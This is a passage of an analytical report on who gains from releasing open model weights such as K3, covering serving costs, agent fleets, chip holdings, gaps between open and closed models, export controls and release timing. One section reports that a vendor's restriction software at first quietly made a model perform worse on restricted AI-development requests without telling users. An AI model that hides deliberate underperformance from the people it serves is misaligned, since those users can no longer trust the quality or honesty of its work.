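Small groups can do more research on pre-training data than it might seem. At the rates that Denain and Wu assume, a chip performs around $2 \times 10^{19}$ training operations a day, which gives the university group about $2 \times 10^{22}$ a month for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study by Li and colleagues that compared collections of web text using runs of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. The group could do about 200 of the smallest runs each month, or two of the largest. In that study, the best collection cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, while most older collections were within a factor of three of each other, so a good result in this field is useful. It is uncertain whether the best text for a small model is also the best for a very large one, partly because large models use up the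 best text and have to include worse text.

Architecture comes last because the most important gains may not show up in a small test. A group with few chips can still build a complete and useful model in a narrow field. According to Epoch AI, the academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 trained for four weeks on 64 V100 chips and scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. For a general language model, only the laboratory with 200,000 chips can run the test that settles whether a new design is better. The start-up with 2,000 chips can do everything the university can, faster, and can also run a few tests a month at a thousandth of full size.

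The kinds of research that a small group can complete also tend to run out of possible improvements sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small piece of code that runs very often. If it already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. A similar limit applies when a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute and agents can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of ten makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and eliminating it entirely makes the whole twice as efficient. A university group that downloads a research-capable model may therefore make quick progress on tools and efficiency in its first year, then find that the remaining improvements are in architecture, where it can propose designs but cannot show that they work at scale.

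## What it costs to run a released model, and who has the chips

Research on tools and efficiency needs few chips for its tests, but it still needs a running model, so a recipient's first expense is inference compute. This cost is fairly easy to estimate for K3 because several companies have published measurements since July.

### Eight new chips at the least

Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, measured the download of K3's weights at 1,561 gigabytes. Moonshot AI trained K3 in its later stages to work with weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte, and published them in that form. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes and fill the memory of fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's B200.

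The usual server has eight B200s, which hold 1,536 gigabytes in total, just too little for the model's weights. Eight B300s, a newer version with 50% more memory, hold 2,304 gigabytes. With the weights loaded, that leaves about 740 gigabytes for everything else, mostly the stored text of the sessions in progress.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to Moonshot's model card. Most of the rest are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Since the next token may need a different 16, the chips have to keep all 896 in memory.

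vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a free program for running open models, gives the minimum as one server with eight B300s or two with eight B200s each. It adds that K3 barely fits on the former and that most companies serving it to customers use several servers. AMD (2026) got it running on eight of its own MI355X chips. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more connected chips, which would be the university group's entire cluster.

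*Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the hourly price of a B300 at $2.26 for the largest cloud companies, which own their chips, $2.52 at smaller specialist clouds and $3.00 at retail. The smallest usable server has eight chips and uses 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it costs between $13,000 and $17,300 a month. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends cost between $104,000 and $138,000 a month.

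Older chips can run K3 too, but at a higher price. Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's H100s, the previous generation, for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. That is nearly three times the retail price of the B300 server.

### From one server to 30,000 agents

SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX to find out how many agents a server can support. It replays 393 recorded sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). Agents read far more than they write. Each step sends the whole conversation again, and the server saves work by keeping in memory the part it has already processed.

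On this benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* (2026) gives about nine simultaneous sessions on B300s when each session receives 57 tokens a second, five at 105 tokens a second, and two at 154. The table assumes that the nine sessions ran on one server of eight chips, the smallest that can hold K3. If they needed two servers, all the costs in the table double.

| Agents at once | Chips | Monthly cost at the owner's price | Monthly cost at retail |
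|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | $26,000 | $35,000 |
| 1,000 | 896 | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| 30,000 | 26,672 | $43 million | $58 million |

The fleet in the last row is the same size as the one on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic runs its own models there, so its actual bill may be very different.

At retail prices, one K3 agent working day and night costs about $1,900 a month, or $23,000 a year. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, enough to pay for fifteen agents. A group that could never have afforded such a researcher may well be able to pay for several agents, though it would still have to check their work.

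These cost estimates may be too high for research, where an agent can often work slowly without much harm. One of vLLM's settings for K3 runs up to 56 AgentX sessions on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, probably at a lower speed for each session. That is about three times as many sessions per chip, so 30,000 agents would need around 8,600 chips. An agent waiting for a training run to finish uses almost no inference compute, so one server can support more agents than it can answer at the same moment.

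Large recipients get more agents for their money. SemiAnalysis finds that B300 servers cost 36% more per token than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 tightly linked chips, at 57 tokens a second, and 60% more at 154 tokens a second. With the retail markup, a small group that rents B300s pays about 1.8 times as much per token as a large cloud company with its own racks. The earlier result that research effort grows in proportion to chips depends on every recipient getting the same number of agents from each chip, so it slightly understates the advantage of the largest recipients.

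### What the agents' experiments cost

On these figures, running an agent takes about nine tenths of a chip. Once the agent keeps one chip busy with experiments, the experiments cost more than running the agent.

Most tests of training methods take far more than one chip. The next table shows what tests of the sizes discussed earlier would cost at $2 an hour for each H100, the price Hyperstack charged. It again assumes that the largest training run takes 100,000 H100s for 90 days.

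| Size of the test | Cost | One K3 agent could run for |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | $432 million | 19,000 years |
| A hundredth | $4.3 million | 190 years |
| A thousandth | $432,000 | 19 years |
| A hundred-thousandth | $4,300 | 2 months |

In research on architectures or pre-training data, the cost of running the agents is almost negligible compared with the cost of the experiments they design. Most recipients who can afford the agents cannot afford many of the experiments.

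The balance is quite different for research on tools and efficiency. In one of Moonshot's tests, models had up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. A day of K3 costs about $64 at the retail price, and a day on an H100 to test the code costs $48. A university group could pay for hundreds of such days each year. Moonshot reports that K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than several other closed models. It also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in development.

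An even split of chips between agents and experiments, which the CES formula favoured in the simplest case, now looks wasteful for anyone training models. It would leave each agent with less than one chip for its experiments, so a test at a hundred-thousandth of full size would take it about 100 days. If the university group runs only one copy of K3 and keeps 56 chips for experiments, its nine agents have about six chips each, and the same test takes roughly two weeks. (Newer chips than the H100 would shorten both times.)

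### Buying tokens from someone else's server

A recipient can use K3 without running it, because once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access by the token. vLLM's developers thank Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal for helping to get K3 working, and all four rent computing to other businesses.

Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, $3 per million tokens of new input, and $0.30 per million tokens of input that its servers have already processed. To compare these prices with the cost of a rented server, we need the number of tokens an agent uses. SemiAnalysis' cost of 11 cents per million tokens implies that a server of eight B300s handles about 160 million tokens an hour, or 18 million for each of nine agents. Nearly all of these tokens are repeated input. Moonshot reports that repeated text makes up more than 90%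 of input in coding work, and in AgentX the share is more than 95%. With those shares, an hour of one agent's work costs between $11 and $13 at Moonshot's prices.

The rented server costs $24 an hour at retail, whether it serves one agent or nine. Buying tokens is therefore cheaper for a group that runs one agent at a time, and costs about the same as renting for a group that runs two. With nine agents, renting costs $2.67 per agent-hour. A project of 800 agent-hours, the length of Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones, would cost around $10,000 in tokens, or about $2,100 if the group kept nine agents running on a rented server for about four days.

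Renting also takes some skill. vLLM's developers warn that K3 sometimes writes tool calls that its own software cannot read, and they advise users to check for this and try again. But Hyperstack had K3 answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software, so a capable group can rent a server for a few days when it needs one.

Competition among sellers should push down the price of K3's tokens, since Moonshot charges several times what it costs to run the model on a full server. At current prices, K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, though well below the $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis cited in The Decoder. K3 is cheaper per token than Sol, so it presumably uses more tokens for each task.

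A small group can use the model by buying tokens, which removes much of the need to have its own chips. But this usually doesn't let the group look inside the model, so interpretability research still needs a copy of the weights and a server to hold them.

### Smaller models and falling prices

Recipients can also save money by using a smaller model. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, and costs an average of $0.32 per task. Moonshot's model card compares the two on several tests close to AI research.

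| Test | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench (improving a trained model) | 36.6 | 34.3 | 41.4 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite (machine-learning research tasks) | 48.3 | 40.4 | 49.9 |
| FrontierSWE (hard software engineering) | 81.2 | 67.3 | 86.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software projects) | 42.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 |

K3's developer chose these tests and ran some of them itself, and the models did not all use the same agent software, so small differences mean little. The drop on SWE-Marathon is too large to dismiss for these reasons. A cheaper model may do nearly as well on a contained research task but far worse on work that takes days, and automating that longer work would save a small group the most labour.

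DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, costs only $0.04 per task. Quilici and colleagues report that eight B300s could handle 384 agent sessions with it, over forty times as many as in the K3 estimate, though each session probably ran more slowly. At $0.04 per task, a user can run an agent many times on the same problem, which helps if a program can check the answers.

Muse Glimmer, the Meta model that fits on one consumer graphics card, is cheaper still. With 30 billion parameters it is about 93 times smaller than K3, and Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The size ratio may overstate the difference, because K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, are perhaps a better guide. R1 correctly answered 71.5% of the questions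 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1% and a 7-billion-parameter one 49.1%. Small models also tend to remember fewer facts, which matters in research because an agent has to know what others have already tried. A group with one consumer card could probably use Muse Glimmer for simple coding and as a subject for experiments, but would need a larger model to plan the research.

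The cost of running a given model keeps falling, partly because chips are improving. Quilici and colleagues find that a B300 gives twelve times the performance per dollar of an H100 on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Better software also lowers the cost. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, vLLM's developers released a small helper model that guesses K3's next few tokens. K3 then checks the guesses in a single pass, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 chips.

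Outsiders can contribute to these savings. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, sped up Moonshot's published code for one of K3's main operations on H100s, and vLLM's developers had tested his changes on newer chips within a day. Everyone who runs K3 can use the faster code, but whoever runs it on the most chips saves the most.

The best open model can get more expensive even as the cost of running any given model falls. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, cost $4 per million tokens of output, and K3 costs nearly four times as much. A recipient with a fixed budget may therefore be able to afford fewer copies of the newest model than it could of the previous one.

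### Who holds the chips

Companies rarely say how many chips they use, so most comparisons rely on what they spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

The chip counts in the table are Denain and Wu's figures for spending on research and development compute, which cover about a year, divided by the cost of renting a chip for a year at $3 an hour. The companies paid other prices for older chips, so the counts are only rough.

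| Developer | Research and development compute | Chips it would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 190,000 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 8,200 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 5,400 |

The invented laboratory with 200,000 chips is therefore about the size of OpenAI's research operation in 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax are much closer to the start-up with 2,000. A fleet of 30,000 K3 agents, at nine per server, would need nearly twice as many chips as the two Chinese companies' combined research budgets could rent, so they could not run it even if they stopped all their experiments. The same fleet would use about 14% of the chips that OpenAI's research budget could rent. The cost of running agents does hold back recipients like these, because a company that wants to copy how the leaders now work has to find the chips for a fleet before it runs any experiments.

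Epoch AI thinks that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much. It expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and limited domestic production hold Chinese companies back. It is less sure about the longer run. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad through cloud companies, or smuggle them. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

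Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions illustrates the effect of the shortage. The company wrote that demand had come close to the limit of its capacity within 48 hours, and that "Our GPUs are feeling it." Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would probably cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy.

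According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, and its yearly revenue had passed $200 million. At $3 an hour per chip, that revenue would rent about 7,600 chips for a year, and the $2 billion would rent about 76,000. Chips that serve customers are not available for research. Publishing the weights let other companies take on some of Moonshot's customers, which may have left it with more chips for building its next model. If so, a developer that is short of chips gains research time by releasing its weights.

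The large cloud companies, by contrast, have the chips to serve K3 to others, and pay about a quarter less for each chip-hour than their retail customers. Start-ups mostly depend on these companies for chips. Renting 2,000 chips at retail costs a start-up $4.3 million a month, which few can pay for long without investors.

Governments that want to run K3 can use their own machines or rent them. *Complex KDA* used public supercomputers in four European countries, but academics have to apply for time on these machines and share them with other fields. A government could give a national AI project priority, which would put it in a much better position than any of its universities.

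Universities' own chips are often old as well as few. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on eight V100s, and the academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 used 64 of them. V100s are two generations older than the H100, and K3 already runs badly on much newer chips. When each user receives 164 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $4.85 on H200s, an improved H100, and $0.21 on GB300 racks. Quilici and colleagues explain that nobody has put much work into tuning K3's software for the H200's generation. A university with a cluster of that age would probably do better to keep its chips for experiments and buy K3 by the token.

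## What a release adds to what each recipient already had

A university that buys K3 by the token could also buy a closed model by the token. If it already does, it gains only where K3 is better or cheaper than the closed model. In the earlier example, a release took the university group from five researchers to fifteen people and agents, but only because the group had no agents before. Probably few groups now have no agents.

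### Chips times the improvement

Let $K$ again be the number of chips that a recipient uses to run agents, and let $q_R$ be the research labour that one chip yields with the released model. Let $q_0$ be the labour it would yield with the best model the recipient could already use. That may be the recipient's own model, an older open one, or a rented closed model that costs the same. The gain from the release is then

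$$\Delta N = K \max(0,\ q_R - q_0)$$

This rule is inferred from the earlier formula for effective researchers and Commey's point that a release matters less to anyone who has a substitute. None of the sources discussed so far states it.

The table uses invented numbers. The released model yields 10 units of labour per chip, and each recipient runs agents on half its chips.

| Recipient | Chips running agents | Labour per chip before | Labour added |
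|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory with a better model of its own | 100,000 | 12 | 0 |
| State or cloud company with an older open model | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| Second-rank laboratory with a fairly good model | 10,000 | 8 | 20,000 |
| Start-up with an older open model | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| University group with an older open model | 32 | 5 | 160 |

The frontier laboratory gains nothing, and it would still gain nothing with a million chips. In practice it might use the released model for the few tasks that the released model does better. The state has as many chips as the laboratory and gains the most labour. Labour doubles for the state, the start-up and the university group, but the state adds 3,125 times as much as the university group.

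Releases therefore favour some holders of many chips but not others. The biggest winners should be states with large data centres but no leading laboratory, cloud companies without a strong model of their own, national research programmes with priority access to public computers, and second-rank laboratories, which have perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute.

How much a second-rank laboratory gains depends on how good its own model is. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had released two weeks earlier, scored 149.9. With the values of $\gamma$ that Cunningham and colleagues use, switching to K2.6 would have given Z.ai between 28% and 65% more labour per chip. But the difference in scores is well within the margin of error, so the true gain may have been zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days after K2.6 and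 scored 158.2, so OpenAI had no reason to run K2.6.

A company can have many chips and still lack a good model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used for K2.5. The two models have almost the same score, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for K2.5, which came out six months later. A company with xAI's chips but no model newer than Grok 4 would have a lot to gain from someone else's weights, because it could run them at a large scale.

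Older open models also reduce what a new release adds. According to The Indian Express, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored lower than K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents complete coding tasks in a terminal. A group that already ran K3 would have gained little from Muse Spark Open for coding. An American agency that refuses to run Chinese models would have gained more, because its best alternative was worse.

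### Four months behind, or eight

For recipients who can rent a closed model, the gain depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap of 8 index points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

Other estimates based on well-known benchmarks are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on trends fitted to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another pooled score.

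Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, compares the two on 17 benchmarks. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

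The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same difference within a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the suite that CAISI chose before seeing any results, it was about eight months behind. CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each question, and every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving the same task. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

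The longer estimates are probably the better guide for AI research, where nobody has published the answers and projects take days. The lag also seems to grow with task length. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which open models trailed further on a long simulated hacking operation than on narrow cyber tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models lack some of the closed models' ability to generalise. Lambert, who is sympathetic to open models, wrote in Interconnects in early 2026 that the lag was 6 to 18 months.

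Open models may lag closed ones by less than the 8–10 months measured on private tests. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI send private questions to open models through third-party hosts, and a host with faulty software can make a model look worse than it is. Closed models may also have an advantage on some private benchmarks because their developers have had access to the questions.

A lag of a few months can make a large difference to research labour. With the values of $\gamma$ used earlier, a model 8 index points better provides between 3.3 and 11 times as many effective researchers per chip. If this is even roughly right, a state running an open model would need several times as many chips as a laboratory with the best closed model to get the same labour.

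### What tests show about research skill

The evidence on open models' ability to do AI research is much thinner. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models*, METR's last time horizon for a Chinese open model was 58 minutes. That model, the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out over eight months earlier. METR has since updated its set of tasks, and *louismegatron's shortform* reports that the results for the newer version include no Chinese model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases. Mozilla's claim that open models can handle tasks of 8–12 hours about four months after closed ones therefore seems to depend largely on extrapolation.

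louismegatron argues that running a weaker model more than once makes up much of the difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$r = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, about the same as one attempt by a closed model that succeeds half the time. This helps only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded, and a model that misunderstands a task may well fail it the same way twice. The second attempt also doubles the compute used for each task.

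METR has tested open models on AI research using RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written news summary and a weak source, reports that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as GPT-4o on these problems and lagged behind other frontier models. DeepSeek's V3 was comparable to Claude 3 Opus on RE-Bench, and to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on other autonomous tasks. If the summary is accurate, these models were further behind at research than at other work. But they date from 2025 and may not be a good guide to K3.

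The most relevant numbers for K3 are Moonshot's own, which put it fairly close to Claude Fable 5 on research tasks. Given CAISI's experience with V4 Pro, it seems wise to treat them as an upper limit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the first joint government test, examined hacking and found K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

None of the independent comparisons described here tested whether an open model could reproduce a published AI paper. CAISI's suite for V4 Pro covered software, hacking, science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Of the 17 benchmarks the WeirdML team used, only its own consists of machine-learning problems. The comparisons also didn't measure how much faster a research team works with K3 than with a rented closed model, which is the number needed to estimate $q_R - q_0$.

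The best closed models give an upper limit on K3's likely capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the underlying model well below the company's own researchers and engineers in capability. If K3 is weaker than that model, it is best thought of as an assistant that needs supervision.

### Renting a closed model

Almost anyone who can pay can already buy AI labour through a closed model. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than three times K3's prices. The difference can be much smaller per task, where K3 costs only about a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol. A university group that can rent Sol and doesn't need to look inside the model therefore gains very little from K3.

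Sellers also set conditions on how customers use their models. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and in June 2026 the company began to enforce this with software. The restricted work includes building pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chips, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. The company argues that the restriction keeps it from "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

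At first, instead of refusing a restricted request, the software made the model less effective without the user's knowledge, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field, building models. Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be saying nobody else could be trusted with AI research, according to Futurism. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within days. Requests that trigger it now go to Claude Opus 4.8 in its apps, and the programming interface blocks them by default.

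Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share covers the work a second-rank laboratory would most like help with. Anthropic says the restriction should not affect most AI research, so a university group that studies interpretability or builds tools should barely notice it. Restrictions of this kind therefore raise the value of open weights mostly for recipients who train large models. However, a laboratory whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8 still gets a strong model. Opus 4.8 scores about 158 on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, well above K2.6.

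Governments can withdraw access altogether, as the US did when its order of 12 June led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals, including its own employees, but the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Its other models stayed available. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

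Losing one model for nineteen days is a nuisance for a university, but a state has to plan for longer exclusions, and released weights insure against them. Suppose the state in the table can rent a closed model that yields 12 units per chip, and would fall back on an older open model that yields 5 if it lost access. If there is no risk of exclusion, a release that yields 10 adds nothing. If there is a 20% chance of exclusion, the release adds 5 units per chip one time in five, which averages 100,000 units across 100,000 chips. If the seller already excludes the state, the gain is 500,000 units. Renting also leaves a record with the seller. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

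### If the best models stay inside the laboratories

The comparison changes if leading laboratories stop selling their best research models. Lambert estimates that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public more than two months after it finished training the model, and he assumes that a better version was already well under way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers the possibility that frontier laboratories reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers.

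Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally that yields 20 units of labour per chip and sells one that yields only 6. The open model, which yields 10, is then the best model outsiders can get. Everyone from the university group to the state gains 4 units per chip from it, whereas in the earlier example they could already rent a better one. Outsiders would still get only half as much labour per chip as the laboratory.

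Withholding the strongest models from sale makes outsiders depend on open weights, but it might also make the next open models weaker. One way to catch up is to train on a stronger model's outputs, and Epoch AI notes that this becomes harder when the strongest models are not on sale.

The gains would be much larger if someone published one of the internal models. A second-rank laboratory might have a tenth of the leader's chips and a model 8 index points behind. By the formula for effective researchers, the leader would then have between 33 and 110 times as much research labour. If the leader's model became public, this would fall to 10 times, the ratio of their chips. The second-rank laboratory would also not have to build the earlier models that had helped to build the published one. The leader would gain nothing, because it already had the model. A small group would gain as much per chip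 as the second-rank laboratory but would have far fewer chips to run the model on.

### What recipients have done with open weights

In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, so nearly two thirds of open-model users also used closed models. They mentioned the cost of infrastructure or compute as a problem more often (27%) than weak performance (17%). The survey covered software developers, and AI researchers may differ, but the pattern suggests that a release often gives people a second option rather than their first.

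Companies have built on each other's weights. DeepSeek, for example, used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to make the smaller versions of R1. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training takes about 4 billion tokens of text, which would cost roughly $60,000 at K3's current output price. DeepSeek could have trained small models itself, so Alibaba's weights mainly saved it time and compute. Lambert also points to published recipes for fine-tuning open models on a particular company's code until they match much larger models on that code.

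Some research needs weights that anyone can host. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI can keep their test questions private because several companies serve the same open model, and they can choose one that does not store what users send. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on rented H200 and B200 chips, which let it control the model's settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out mistakes in the set-up. UK AISI planned to wait for K3's weights before testing the model on the same basis as earlier open ones. CAISI and UK AISI are public bodies with modest numbers of chips, and they gained the ability to inspect a rival country's model more thoroughly than they could have through its developer's service.

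Some public programmes prefer to build their own models. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has been building speech models in its own language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Downloading K3 would have given neither of them control over the training data. But a government that used K3 to speed up its own AI research would have little reason to announce it, so the recipients with the most to gain may also be the hardest to observe.

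## What each answer implies for release rules and chip controls

If the gains go mainly to groups with many chips, a release mostly speeds up a short list of rivals that governments can identify. Governments can then respond with export controls and checks on large cloud customers, and developers can choose when to publish. If small groups gain a lot, these measures miss most recipients, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the developer publishes at all. Most of the rules and proposals below are about chips, trade or misuse, so applying them to models that do AI research takes some inference.

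### Export controls and rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. BIS (2026) announced a rule against such remote access on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later.

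A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers also have to ask whether a data centre has such customers. An Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800 units under the official formula, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A group renting 64 of them would use about a twelfth of the limit, while a start-up renting 2,000 in one place would have more than twice the limit.

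The limit is better suited to stopping large training runs than to stopping research. Under the earlier assumption about the largest runs, 760 H100s can finish a test at a thousandth of full size in 12 days, or about eight tests a day at a hundred-thousandth of full size. A Chinese laboratory could in principle spread its agents and small experiments over several unconnected data centres, each below the limit, though BIS might well treat that as evasion. The laboratory could not train its next large model that way.

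Moonshot offers some early evidence on how much chips matter to a company that already has a research-capable model. It rents most of its training chips and prefers to rent them abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot expects this delay even though it can use K3 to help develop K4. However, these forecasts come from unnamed people, and the interval includes the final training run as well as the research. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the restrictions would have a major effect on large pre-training runs. The expected delay is therefore better evidence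 about how chips affect building models than about how they affect finding new ideas.

Z.ai's latest release suggests the opposite. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, is late, and in the meantime the company has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, research has made up for part of the company's chip shortage, though the company has thousands of chips.

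Export controls also weaken over time. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips, according to Singh, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that Moonshot, DeepSeek and others have already used Nvidia chips that the US bars from export to China. Export controls also don't restrict domestic rivals. An American company with 200,000 chips and a weak model would gain as much from a release as a foreign state in the same position.

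### Publishing later

A developer can reduce what its rivals gain by waiting, and Commey's formula gives an idea of how much. With $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ as before, actor $i$'s gain, added up over all dates after a delay $D$, is

$$\int_D^\infty q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\,dt = \frac{q_i}{\lambda_i}\,e^{-\lambda_i D}$$

so the delay costs the actor a share $1 - e^{-\lambda_i D}$ of the total. In the earlier example, a rival laboratory would find a substitute in four months on average and a university group in five years. A delay of 100 days costs the laboratory 56% of its gain and the university 5%. The sum assumes that the model stays useful for ever. If it is worthless after a year, the losses are 59% and 29%, so waiting still hurts the rival about twice as much.

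Delays of this length already happen. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model appears, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks the motive for delaying is now mostly commercial. A 12-day delay would reduce the laboratory's gain by only about 9%.

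A release also weakens the controls on distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Safeguards against distillation are part of the reason for Z.ai's delay, according to The Business Times. (Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation.) These safeguards work because the company that runs the model can monitor requests. Anyone who hosts a released model can generate as many training examples as their chips allow, without being monitored. So if chips determine who gains from a release, the strongest case for withholding weights concerns recipients with enough chips to use the model's answers at scale.

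### When the recipients are too small to notice

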